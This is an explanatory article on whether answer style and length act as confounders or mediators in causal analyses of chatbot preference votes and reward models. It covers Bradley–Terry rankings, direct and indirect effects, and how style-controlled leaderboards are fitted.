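# Style as confounder or mediator in causal analyses of preference scores

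## Preference scores, style and the causal terms

A preference score measures how strongly people, or a program standing in for them, prefer an answer or the language model that wrote it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce explanations, advice, drafts and other text, much of which has no answer key. Developers therefore compare models by asking which of two answers someone would rather have. Better content raises these scores, but so do length, headings, bullet points and bold type, and analysts try to work out how much each contributes to a model's score. This is partly a statistical problem, but the larger difficulty is deciding what to ask, because a longer answer often contains more information.

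### Votes, judge models and reward models

The best-known collection of human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote. By 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 422 text models based on 9,191,536 votes.

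Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because a large crowd cannot share one grading rubric. Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. Voters became harder to please, with the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rising by 1.71 percentage points a month, yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Individual votes are still noisy. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, compared 100 user votes with the choices of three expert annotators and found 68% agreement excluding ties, where chance would give 50%.

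Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so a language model often replaces the voter. This judge model receives a prompt and two responses, with an instruction to pick the better one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) treats such judging as a scalable approximation to human preference and gives the example of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4 acts as judge.

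A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, without comparing the response to another. Developers train it on past preferences so that the responses people chose get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. Its main use is in training chatbots through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat product whose developers used reward models both for this training and to compute win rates when they evaluated new versions.

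A distortion in preference scores can therefore harm both leaderboards and training. If voters favor longer answers regardless of content, a leaderboard can rank a wordy model above a better one, and training can produce chatbots that pad their answers.

### From votes to strengths

Turning a pile of wins and losses into a ranking takes a statistical model, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that $m$ beats $m'$ to

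$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'})}}.$$

Predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding ten to every strength changes nothing. Analysts therefore fix one competitor's strength at zero and measure the rest against it. They fit the model by finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which amounts to a logistic regression with one coefficient per competitor. The order of the votes doesn't affect the fit because, in the model, each competitor's strength is constant.

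Leaderboards usually report strengths on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. One unit of $\xi$ is then about 174 points. LMSYS, which ran the site, reported in its update *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1217 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo 1112. The gap of 105 points is 105/174, or about 0.60 units of $\xi$. Since $e^{-0.60}$ is about 0.55, the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will win 1/1.55 of the votes, or about 65 in 100, with a tie counting as half a win.

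The gaps near the top of a leaderboard are much smaller. In November 2026, 35 points separated the first and fifteenth models on Arena's text board. On the chess scale, a 35-point lead corresponds to about 55 wins in 100, so a stylistic habit that changes a few votes in every hundred is enough to reorder models this close together.

Reward models rest on the same formula, with a function of the text where the strength was. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, write the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, given prompt $x$, as

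$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. For each pair in the data, training tries to make $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ small, with $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. If the winner scores one point above the loser, this penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the penalty is 1.31.

The penalty does not depend on why the winner won. If longer responses win more often than chance, and the reward model has no better measure of the reason than length, a function that adds a little for length will fit the data better. The raw score also has no absolute meaning, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by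 its accuracy on pairs held out of training, its calibration and its effect in use.

### What counts as style

In practice, style means whatever surface properties an analyst chooses to measure. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang counted tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, bold phrases and lists for Arena's style-controlled leaderboard (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 decisive votes on a French government-backed arena, has a longer list that also includes code, emoji, readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure. Other analysts would add tone, such as how formal or friendly an answer sounds.

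Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come close to giving a principle behind these lists. They observe that a reader can judge length and style without seeing the prompt, but can't check that way whether a response is factually correct or follows instructions. This works well enough as a rule for which features to count, but it doesn't establish that those features are superficial.

Take someone who asks how to bleed a radiator and gets these two answers:

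You turn off the heating and let the radiator cool. Then you hold a cloth under the valve, open the valve a quarter turn with the key, and close it when water comes out instead of air.

> 1. Turn off the heating and let the radiator cool.
> 2. Hold a cloth under the valve.
> 3. Open the valve a quarter turn with the key.
> 4. Close it when water comes out instead of air.

Two answers can give the same instructions for bleeding a radiator and differ only in that one numbers the steps. Any automatic count will record the difference as style. For someone doing the job, the numbering is part of the help, because they can look away and find their place again. A voter with no radiator to bleed might choose the same answer because it looks organised. The vote log records both votes the same way, without the reason for either.

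Style features are also hard to separate from each other. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, as *What Wins a Vote?* points out, so a correlation between lists and votes may be due to length. Length is in turn hard to separate from content. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, a complete answer usually needs some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and concise are rare, and data with few such answers provide little evidence of how voters would judge them.

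### Treatment, outcome and the variables in between

Saying that length *causes* votes means that changing the length would change the votes. In causal analysis, the treatment is the variable one imagines changing (here, length), and the outcome is the variable one measures afterwards (here, votes). Potential outcomes are the outcomes the same case would have under each value of the treatment, and the causal effect is the difference between them.

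Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply potential outcomes to preferences by writing $L(x; y, y')$ for the vote a person would cast on prompt $x$ if shown responses $y$ and $y'$. A vote log contains one such value for each case, so nobody observes how the same person would have voted if $y$ had been half as long. Analysts can't recover that vote for the individual, so they estimate averages by comparing different cases. The comparison is fair only if the cases are alike in the ways that matter. Whether they are depends on how the other variables connect to the treatment and the outcome.

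Smoking in pregnancy is a standard illustration outside AI. The treatment is the mother's smoking and the outcome is the death of the infant. In these diagrams an arrow means "causes":

- Confounder: smoking ← poverty → infant death
- Mediator: smoking → low birthweight → infant death
- Collider: smoking → low birthweight ← birth defect

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If poverty makes mothers more likely to smoke and also endangers their babies in other ways, smokers' babies would die more often even if smoking did no harm. A fair comparison would therefore have to adjust for poverty, for example by comparing mothers with similar incomes.

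A mediator is a variable through which a treatment produces part of its effect on an outcome. For example, smoking during pregnancy lowers birthweight, and low birthweight is dangerous. An analyst who compares only babies of equal weight therefore leaves some of the harm from smoking out of the estimate.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Conditioning on it, by looking only at cases that share a value of it or by including it in a regression, links its causes even if they were unrelated. Birthweight is a collider as well as a mediator, because birth defects lower it as smoking does. Conditioning on birthweight produced results that puzzled epidemiologists for decades. Smokers' babies died more often overall, but *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts Yerushalmy's finding that, among babies of low birthweight, they died less often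 than nonsmokers' babies.

An invented example shows how both can be true. In each group of 1,000 babies, 20 have a birth defect that makes them small and kills half of them. Smoking makes another 180 babies small, and 5% of those die. No other babies are small or die.

| | Small babies | Deaths | Deaths among small babies | Deaths per 1,000 babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers who smoke | 200 | 19 | 9.5% | 19 |
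| Mothers who don't | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 |

Maternal smoking nearly doubles infant deaths, yet it appears protective among small babies. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, drawing on the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, explains that a small baby whose mother didn't smoke must be small for some other reason, often one more harmful than smoking. Adjusting for birthweight therefore makes the comparison unfair unless one also adjusts for those other reasons.

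Chatbot votes also involve mediators and confounders. If the treatment is which model wrote the answer, length is a mediator, because the model determines how long the answer is and the length may affect the vote. If the treatment is length itself, the amount a model has to say is a possible confounder, because it can make an answer both longer and better. The voter can also be a confounder. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw long answers full of jargon, and experts also like detailed answers. Pooling their votes with everyone else's makes detail look more popular with the general public than it is.

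### One association, two explanations

There is little doubt that length and approval go together. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, found that length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured, even after controlling for the prompt, the model and the response's position on the screen.

Some of this looks like bias. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. But an answer that is too short may also leave out something the reader needed, so its low rating may not reflect length alone. Li and colleagues similarly acknowledge that, in their own adjusted leaderboard, length may correlate with substantive quality in ways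 their analysis does not account for.

Suppose, then, that the longer answer wins 60 votes in 100. Voters may be rewarding length as such, taking bulk for effort or thoroughness:

- length → vote

Or they may be rewarding content, which takes up room:

- length ← content → vote

Either diagram, or a mixture of the two, can produce the 60 votes. Padding an answer with sentences that add nothing would gain it votes under the first diagram but not under the second. The log of ordinary votes doesn't include a padded version of each answer, so an analyst has to create one by rewriting the answer or make strong enough assumptions about content to do without it.

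## Which effect is being asked for

Whether length is a confounder or a mediator depends on what the analyst imagines changing. On a leaderboard, the analyst usually imagines changing the model, and wants to know how the vote would have gone if model A had answered the prompt instead of model B. The prompt and the voter are already fixed at that point, but the answer's length depends on which model writes it, so length can mediate the model's effect on the vote rather than confound it.

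### When the model is the treatment

*On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six definitions and recommends one. Under it, a confounder is a variable that precedes the treatment and belongs to some minimal set of variables that removes confounding. A set is minimal if controlling for only part of it would not be enough. On a causal diagram, "precedes" can mean that the treatment doesn't cause the variable. When the treatment is which model answered, the answer's length, headings and bold type can't be confounders, because the treatment causes them.

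Length is easy to mistake for a confounder because people often check only whether a variable is correlated with both the treatment and the outcome, which is also true of a mediator. Some models write longer answers than others, and longer answers win more votes. The analyst can't tell from correlations in the vote log whether length is a confounder or a mediator, and has to rely on knowing how the text was produced.

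A confounder would affect both which models are paired and which one wins. Compar:IA, the French arena behind *What Wins a Vote?*, gets 72% of its decisive votes from random pairings, but 19% come from pairs that users picked. If programmers tend to pick a model that is good at code, that model will get an unusually favorable mix of prompts, and its win rate will overstate how well it would do on everyone's questions. The type of task is then a confounder. Random pairing removes this confounding but not the influence of length, because each model still writes answers of its usual length whichever opponent it gets.

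### When style is the treatment

An analyst may instead ask how the vote would change if an answer had more bold type or longer sentences. The model is then a possible confounder, because it affects both the answer's style and its quality. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a one-standard-deviation increase in average sentence length was associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning before adjusting for which model wrote the answer, and 2.3% higher odds after. Most of the apparent reward for long sentences came from differences between the models that write them and the models that don't. For bold type, the adjustment lowered the figure from 29.1% to 11.0%.

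Adjusting for which model wrote an answer doesn't account for differences among that model's answers, so the content of each answer may still confound the effect of length.

Content can also be a mediator. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports results from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, a version of GPT-4. When the researchers told the baseline model to be as concise as possible, it won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. The request for detail presumably changed the content of the responses as well as their length, so the gap measures the effect of asking for detail. Padding the ordinary responses with empty sentences would be a different treatment and might produce a very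 different result.

As a mediator, content comes after length instead of before it:

- length → content → vote

An "effect of length" is not well defined until the analyst says how the answer would become longer. The causal direction between length and content depends on the intervention and can't be determined from the finished text alone. If an editor adds a missing step, the new content makes the answer longer, whereas if a user asks for 500 words, the model has to add content to reach that length.

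### Why the name matters

Researchers often call the same variable both a confounder and a mediator. The abstract of *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* lists the preference for longer outputs among "simple, known confounders" and later calls the difference in length a mediator to control for. In the paper's causal diagram, the model affects the judge's preference both directly and through length, which Dubois and colleagues call an undesirable mediator. When Li and colleagues introduce style control on Chatbot Arena, they give response length as an example of a confounding variable and add that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation."

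Later papers have tended to keep only the word "confounder". *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts AlpacaEval's method and describes it as removing length "as a confounding factor". *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, uses the heading "Confounder analysis" for a regression on length, headers, lists, bold text and whether the response contains citations. It treats these as superficial attributes, which is a strange description of citations, since a clinician can use one to check a claim before acting on it.

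Calling length a confounder rather than a mediator affects how people read the results. VanderWeele and Shpitser observe that people who speak of confounders usually assume that controlling for all of them is enough to remove confounding, and that controlling for any one of them helps. A style-controlled leaderboard would be a corrected version of the raw one if length were a confounder, but if length is a mediator, the two leaderboards measure different effects and both can be correct.

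There is a reasonable defense of the Arena usage. Li and colleagues want their scores to reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", so perhaps the treatment they have in mind is the substance of the answer and not the identity of the model. A model gives its answers both their substance and their style, which produces this path:

- substance ← model → style → vote

On that diagram, style is a confounder of the effect of substance, and controlling for it blocks the confounding path. But the diagram is correct only if substance has no effect on style. Li and colleagues mention a case where it does, since working through a reasoning question step by step may make the answer both longer and better. Their regression also contains no measure of substance. Its one coefficient per model captures everything the model contributes apart from the measured style features.

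### Total, direct and indirect effects

An estimand is the quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. To define the possible estimands here, suppose that an answer from model $a$ or model $b$ always competes against an ordinary answer from $b$. Let $V(m)$ be the vote that an answer from model $m$ would receive: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and 1/2 for a tie. Let $L(m)$ be the length that $m$ would naturally give its answer, and let $V(m,\ell)$ be the vote if $m$ wrote the answer with its length set to $\ell$. $E$ denotes an average over prompts and voters.

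The total effect of replacing $b$ with $a$ is everything the switch does to the vote:

$$\text{TE} = E[V(a)] - E[V(b)].$$

Model $b$ playing against itself wins half the time, so the total effect is simply $a$'s win rate minus 50 percentage points.

A direct effect leaves out what comes through length. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) finds the origin of today's direct-effect concepts in the early papers of Robins, an epidemiologist and statistician. All of them ask whether the outcome would differ if the first cause changed while the second "remained unchanged", but they disagree about what it means to remain unchanged. The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same value for everyone:

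$$\text{CDE}(\ell) = E[V(a,\ell)] - E[V(b,\ell)].$$

The controlled direct effect can differ at each length. At 30 words, two models may be almost equally good because neither has room for more than the main point, but at 800 words, one may still have useful things to add while the other repeats itself. The question "Which model is better at equal length?" is therefore incomplete unless the answer is the same at every length.

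The natural direct effect lets the length vary from prompt to prompt. It gives each of $a$'s answers the length that $b$ would have chosen:

$$\text{NDE} = E[V(a,L(b))] - E[V(b)].$$

If $b$ names a capital city in five words and explains the French Revolution in 600, then $a$ gets five words and 600 words as well. The natural indirect effect does the reverse, keeping $b$ as the author and changing only the length of its answers to what $a$ would have chosen:

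$$\text{NIE} = E[V(b,L(a))] - E[V(b)].$$

VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, credits these definitions to Robins and Greenland and to Pearl. The controlled direct effect generally has no indirect counterpart, because fixing an answer's length blocks the path through length but leaves the direct path open, whatever the length.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) explains the differences using a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. Someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug, given how people actually use aspirin, needs the total effect. Someone deciding whether patients should take aspirin with the drug needs the controlled direct effect with and without aspirin. A manufacturer planning a version that causes no headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would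 still take aspirin for their other headaches.

AlpacaEval's motivating question is what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's outputs were as long as the baseline's. Taken literally, this question is about a natural direct effect, because the baseline's length varies with the instruction. Dubois and colleagues instead cite methods for estimating a controlled direct effect. The two effects are the same in their regression because it includes only the difference in length, and a difference of zero affects the prediction in the same way whether both outputs have 50 words or 500. Real preferences may not behave this way. The researchers list as a limitation their assumption that one would like to compare the models as if they wrote at the same length.

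Suppose model A has a 0.60 log-odds advantage over model B on every prompt, or about 104 Elo points. A direct effect accounts for 0.20 of this, perhaps because A makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining 0.40 comes through A's longer answers. A's raw win rate is $\sigma(0.60)$, or 64.6%, so the total effect is 14.6 percentage points above the 50% baseline. If A's answers were as long as B's, A would win $\sigma(0.20)$, or 55.0%, of comparisons, so the natural direct effect is 5.0 points. If B's answers were as long as A's, they would beat B's original answers $\sigma(0.40)$, or 59.9%, of the time, so the natural indirect effect is 9.9 points.

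The direct and indirect effects add up to 14.9 points, slightly more than the total, because equal steps in log-odds produce smaller steps in probability farther from 50%. VanderWeele avoids the discrepancy by using a slightly different indirect effect, which keeps A as the author and measures how many points it loses when its answers shrink to B's length. That loss is 64.6 − 55.0, or 9.6 points, and adding it to the direct effect gives the total of 14.6. Anyone comparing published indirect effects should check which version the researchers used.

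Working in log-odds instead of percentages doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose A's advantage at equal length is 0.60 log-odds. A writes the longer answer on half the prompts, which raises its log-odds of winning by 1.0, and B writes the longer answer on the other half, which lowers A's log-odds by 1.0. A then wins 83.2% of the first half and 40.1% of the second. Its overall win rate is 61.7%, which corresponds to only 0.48 log-odds. Adding length to the regression would raise A's coefficient from 0.48 to 0.60, even though A's and B's answers have the same average length.

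Statisticians call this noncollapsibility, and Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999) distinguish it from confounding in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*. VanderWeele warns that logistic coefficients tend to grow as variables are added to the regression. Subtracting the controlled coefficient from the uncontrolled one therefore generally understates the indirect effect when the outcome is common, as wins are in arena data. So style may still account for part of a model's success even if the model's coefficient hardly changes under style control.

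Random pairing alone is also not enough to estimate any of these direct effects. Robins and Greenland showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) that randomizing only the treatment doesn't separate its direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

### Two paths through length

So far the example has treated the 0.40 that comes through length as one effect. It is better to divide it in two:

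- length → content → vote
- length → impression → vote

On the first path, the extra words contain something the voter wants, such as a missing step or a useful warning. On the second, the extra words only make the answer look more thorough. Most people who want to remove "length bias" are worried about the second path and would not want to remove the effect of the first.

There is some evidence for the path through content, at least when the voter is a language model. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response and does depend on length. In controlled experiments, they found that length affects evaluations by changing information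 mass. They propose comparing responses within the same range of lengths, so that length doesn't confound the assessment of quality. But if length works through information, matching on length also removes differences in how much information the responses contain, which makes sense only for someone who doesn't want to give credit for the extra information.

In the example, let 0.30 of A's advantage come through content and 0.10 through impression. There are now three win rates to choose from:

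| What counts toward A's advantage | Log-odds | A's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 0.60 | 64.6% |
| Everything except impression | 0.50 | 62.2% |
| Only what doesn't come through length | 0.20 | 55.0% |

Someone who thinks a response deserves credit for extra content but not for looking thorough would want 62.2%. The raw win rate is about 2 points too high and the length-controlled rate is about 7 points too low, so controlling for length makes the error larger.

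Controlling for length can also improve the estimate. Suppose a model C also has an advantage of 0.60 over B and writes longer answers, but only 0.10 of the advantage comes from the added content and 0.30 comes from impression. Its raw win rate is again 64.6% and its length-controlled rate is again 55.0%. If only the effect of impression were removed, C would win 57.4% of the time, so the raw rate is about 7 points too high and the controlled rate is about 2 points too low.

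Word counts can't distinguish A from C. Let $d$ be the difference in length, $\delta$ the direct advantage, and $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_I$ the gains per unit of length through content and impression. Then

$$\text{log-odds of winning} = \delta + \lambda_C d + \lambda_I d = \delta + (\lambda_C+\lambda_I)d.$$

The regression can estimate the sum $\lambda_C+\lambda_I$, but any two numbers with that sum fit the votes equally well. Even a million more votes would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. Counting headings or lists doesn't solve the problem either, because a list can win votes in both ways, as the numbered radiator instructions could. The analyst needs something that changes either content or length while the other stays fixed. Options include a separate measure of what each answer contains and an experiment with padded answers.

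The middle row of the table also needs its own estimand. One way to define it is to set impression to the same value $i$ for both models while each model keeps the content it would naturally produce, $K(m)$:

$$E[V(a,K(a),i)] - E[V(b,K(b),i)].$$

This treats content and impression as two mediators and fixes only one of them. *Cross-direct effects in settings with two mediators* studies effects of this kind, which can combine natural and controlled values.

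One could instead leave length alone and switch off only the arrow from length to impression. Pearl shows how to define this path-specific effect, but it is harder to estimate because one would need to know how people would vote on an answer with the content of A's 500 words and the look of B's 200. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) recounts a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, such an effect can't be estimated if the treatment affects a variable that, like length here, has both an active path and a switched-off path to the outcome.

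### Over-adjustment

Over-adjustment means controlling for a variable that carries part of the effect one wants to measure. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines it as controlling for an intermediate variable on the causal path, or for a "descending proxy" of one, which is a consequence of the intermediate variable. In style control, word count can be a descending proxy for content, because responses with more content use more words. Controlling for word count can therefore remove part of the effect of content, even if the analyst never measured content.

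*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined whether training a model to write in a certain style also changed how often it made required disclosures. The researchers first adjusted for response length, but discarded the result because the training had itself changed the length. Instead, they assigned length targets and compared responses by target, regardless of actual length. The assigned lengths reproduced most of the gap in disclosures, so the researchers concluded that length was sufficient to produce that much of the gap. They did not conclude that the style training had worked through length. Likewise, in arena data, showing that padding can win votes doesn't show that a particular model won its votes by padding.

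Whether an adjustment goes too far depends on the estimand. In the example of models A and B, controlling for length removes 0.40 log-odds. All of this is over-adjustment if the goal is to estimate the total effect, 0.30 is if the goal is to remove only the part due to impression, and none is if the goal is to compare A and B at equal length.

### The effect of an attribute on a reward

Questions about a reward model usually have a different treatment. Nobody is replacing one chatbot with another. The analyst wants to know how the score changes when a response gains or loses some attribute, such as a list. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, write $W=1$ for a response with the attribute and $W=0$ for one without it. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of the same response that differ only in $W$. With $X$ as the prompt and $R$ as the reward, the average treatment effect is

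$$\text{ATE} = E[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))].$$

It averages over all the responses in the data, whether or not they have the attribute already. Two other estimands restrict the average to one group. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers responses that have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers those that don't:

$$\text{ATT} = E[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1],$$

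$$\text{ATU} = E[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0].$$

The ATT and ATU can have opposite signs. Suppose 400 of 1,000 responses contain a list, mostly because they give instructions. Removing the lists would lower their average reward by 0.5, so the ATT is +0.5. The other 600 responses are mostly explanations and stories, and adding lists to them would lower their average reward by 0.1, so the ATU is −0.1. The ATE is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.1)$, or +0.14. Someone who saw only the ATE might wrongly conclude that adding lists to the responses without them would raise their average reward.

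The difference in average reward between responses with lists and responses without them is not the same as any of these effects. If the instructions are also more accurate than the stories, part of that difference will come from accuracy rather than from the lists.

Length is harder to fit to these definitions than lists are. Two responses can't differ only in length, because the longer one needs extra text of some kind. Reber and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity with helpfulness, where asking a language model to make a response more helpful is a different intervention from asking it to do so by adding relevant information. An analyst who reports the effect of length on reward should say whether the longer version repeats itself, explains the same points more slowly or contains new facts.

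### Choosing the effect for the decision

Statistics can't determine which paths ought to count. In Pearl's example of hiring discrimination, a court wants to know whether an applicant's sex directly affected the decision. It leaves out any effect through qualifications because qualifications are a legitimate reason to hire someone. Style control uses the same formulas but reverses the judgment, treating the direct effect as legitimate and the effect through style as suspect.

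For **choosing an assistant**, the total effect is a sensible starting point. If a company plans to give its staff model A unmodified, they will read A's answers at their usual length, and 64.6% is how often they would prefer them. If the company cares how useful the answers are after the first glance, it may also want to discount impression, which lowers the figure to 62.2%. A company that intends to limit every answer to 100 words needs the controlled direct effect at 100 words. An ordinary length-controlled leaderboard provides this only if the models' relative strength is the same at every length.

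**Ranking capability** is harder, because people disagree about whether a fuller answer shows ability or just habit. The case for comparing models at equal length is that a user can change a habit with a short instruction. Dubois and colleagues argue similarly that a benchmark shouldn't depend too much on the prompting strategy, since users usually think of an evaluation as being about the model. But an instruction to write more doesn't help every model equally. In their experiment, asking for as much detail as possible raised GPT-4's win rate from 50.0% to 64.3% (about 0.59 log-odds) and the much weaker Alpaca-7B's from 2.6% to 2.9% (about 0.11). Alpaca may have had less to add or been worse at following the instruction, but either would be a failure of capability. If B couldn't produce A's extra content when asked, removing that content from A's score seems wrong. The better estimand then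 removes impression alone, though it is much harder to estimate.

Training a reward model calls for a similar separation, and errors matter more here because the scores change how the chatbot behaves. The reward should stay the same when a response gets longer without becoming more useful, and should rise when the added words help. A reward model that ignored everything associated with length could give an incomplete answer the same score as a complete one. Training a chatbot on those scores would do little to make it include the missing parts.

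For **auditing a reward model**, the choice of effect depends on the auditor's concern. The ATU is relevant if the auditor worries that training will push a chatbot to add lists where it now writes prose. The ATT is better for measuring how much the lists already in a dataset contributed to the scores there. If the attribute is length, the auditor has to choose the added text just as carefully, because raising the score for repeated sentences is a fault in the reward model, but raising it for an additional correct step may be appropriate.

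## Fitting a ranking that controls for style

Style control adds a few columns to the regression that turns votes into strengths. Each row of the data is still one vote between two answers, and the original columns still identify the models that wrote them. The new columns record how much the answers differ in length, headings or whatever else the analyst measured. With a single style feature, the regression is

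$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma z,$$

where $z$ is the scaled difference between A's answer and B's, and $\gamma$ is the change in the log-odds per unit of $z$. The leaderboard then ranks the models by $\xi$ alone. This amounts to predicting every vote with $z$ at zero, as if the two answers had matched in style.

### The procedure

1. Choose the style features and count them in both answers. The choice should come before anyone sees the controlled ranking, because different sets of features can produce different winners.
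2. Convert each pair of counts into a scaled difference that is positive when A's answer has more.
3. Fit the model columns and the style columns together, counting a tie as half a win. Estimating $\gamma$ without the model columns would credit length with wins that long-winded models earned by being better.
4. Set every style difference to zero. This leaves a strength for each model or, after averaging over prompts, a win rate.
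5. Estimate the uncertainty, and publish the uncontrolled ranking beside the controlled one.

Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 400, a scaled difference of $z=0.8$, and the length coefficient $\gamma$ is 0.25. Length then adds 0.20 to A's log-odds of winning. If A wins 55% of such comparisons, the regression rates the two models as equally strong, because a 55% win rate corresponds to log-odds of about 0.20, which the extra length fully accounts for.

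To try this on real data, readers can use the 140,000 votes that LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, released with counts of tokens and Markdown elements such as headings, lists and bold type. LMArena later published Arena-Rank, the open-source package that computes its leaderboards, with an example notebook for style control.

Analysts often use the bootstrap to get confidence intervals. They draw votes at random, with replacement, until the new log is as long as the original, then repeat the scaling and the fit. After several hundred rounds, the middle 95% of a model's estimated strengths is its 95% confidence interval. In arena data, drawing whole conversations is safer than drawing single votes. About 30% of the votes that LMArena analysed came from someone who had already voted in the same conversation, and one conversation had 118 votes.

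Arena stopped bootstrapping in July 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a formula now gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. Arena also began giving less weight to battles that appear often in the data, so that new and retired models would count fairly. The new weighting widened the intervals and produced more ties.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling variation, not for the choice of style features, and it can make a narrow lead look safer than it is. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their influence on the ranking, can change Chatbot Arena's top model.

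### Scaling the differences

The scaling in step 2 determines which differences the regression treats as large. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the 2024 post in which Li and colleagues introduced style control on Chatbot Arena, gives the example of a 20-token gap. Between answers of 500 and 520 tokens it is barely noticeable, but between answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is a doubling. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the sum:

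$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}.$$

Length-controlled AlpacaEval instead divides the difference by its standard deviation and applies the hyperbolic tangent, written tanh, which flattens out at 1 and −1. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the technical report on a rival arena, describes its feature simply as the difference in the number of tokens. If the standard deviation is 400 tokens, the three choices give:

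| Lengths of A and B | Difference in standard deviations | tanh of that | Difference over sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 520 and 500 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 40 and 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 800 and 400 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 and 2,000 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

If length enters the model as a plain difference, the two-thousandth extra token has the same effect as the first. With tanh, the effect levels off as the difference grows. With a ratio, doubling an answer's length has the same effect whether it had 20 words or 2,000. Each curve is an assumption, which an analyst with enough data can check by sorting votes into bands of length difference and comparing the observed win rates with the predicted ones.

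The ratio works poorly for counts that are often zero. It is 1 for one heading against none and also for twenty against none, and it is undefined if neither answer has a heading. Adding one to the sum in the denominator solves both problems, giving 0.50 for one heading against none, 0.95 for twenty against none and 0 when neither answer has any.

After computing the ratio, LMSYS normalises each feature to make the coefficients comparable. An analyst should do this by dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. Many software packages also subtract the mean by default, and if that mean isn't exactly zero, $z=0$ no longer represents two answers of equal length.

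### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

LMSYS cites length-controlled AlpacaEval as a precedent for its own method. The benchmark has one judge model and one baseline $b$, and Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{d_x}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,h_x\right).$$

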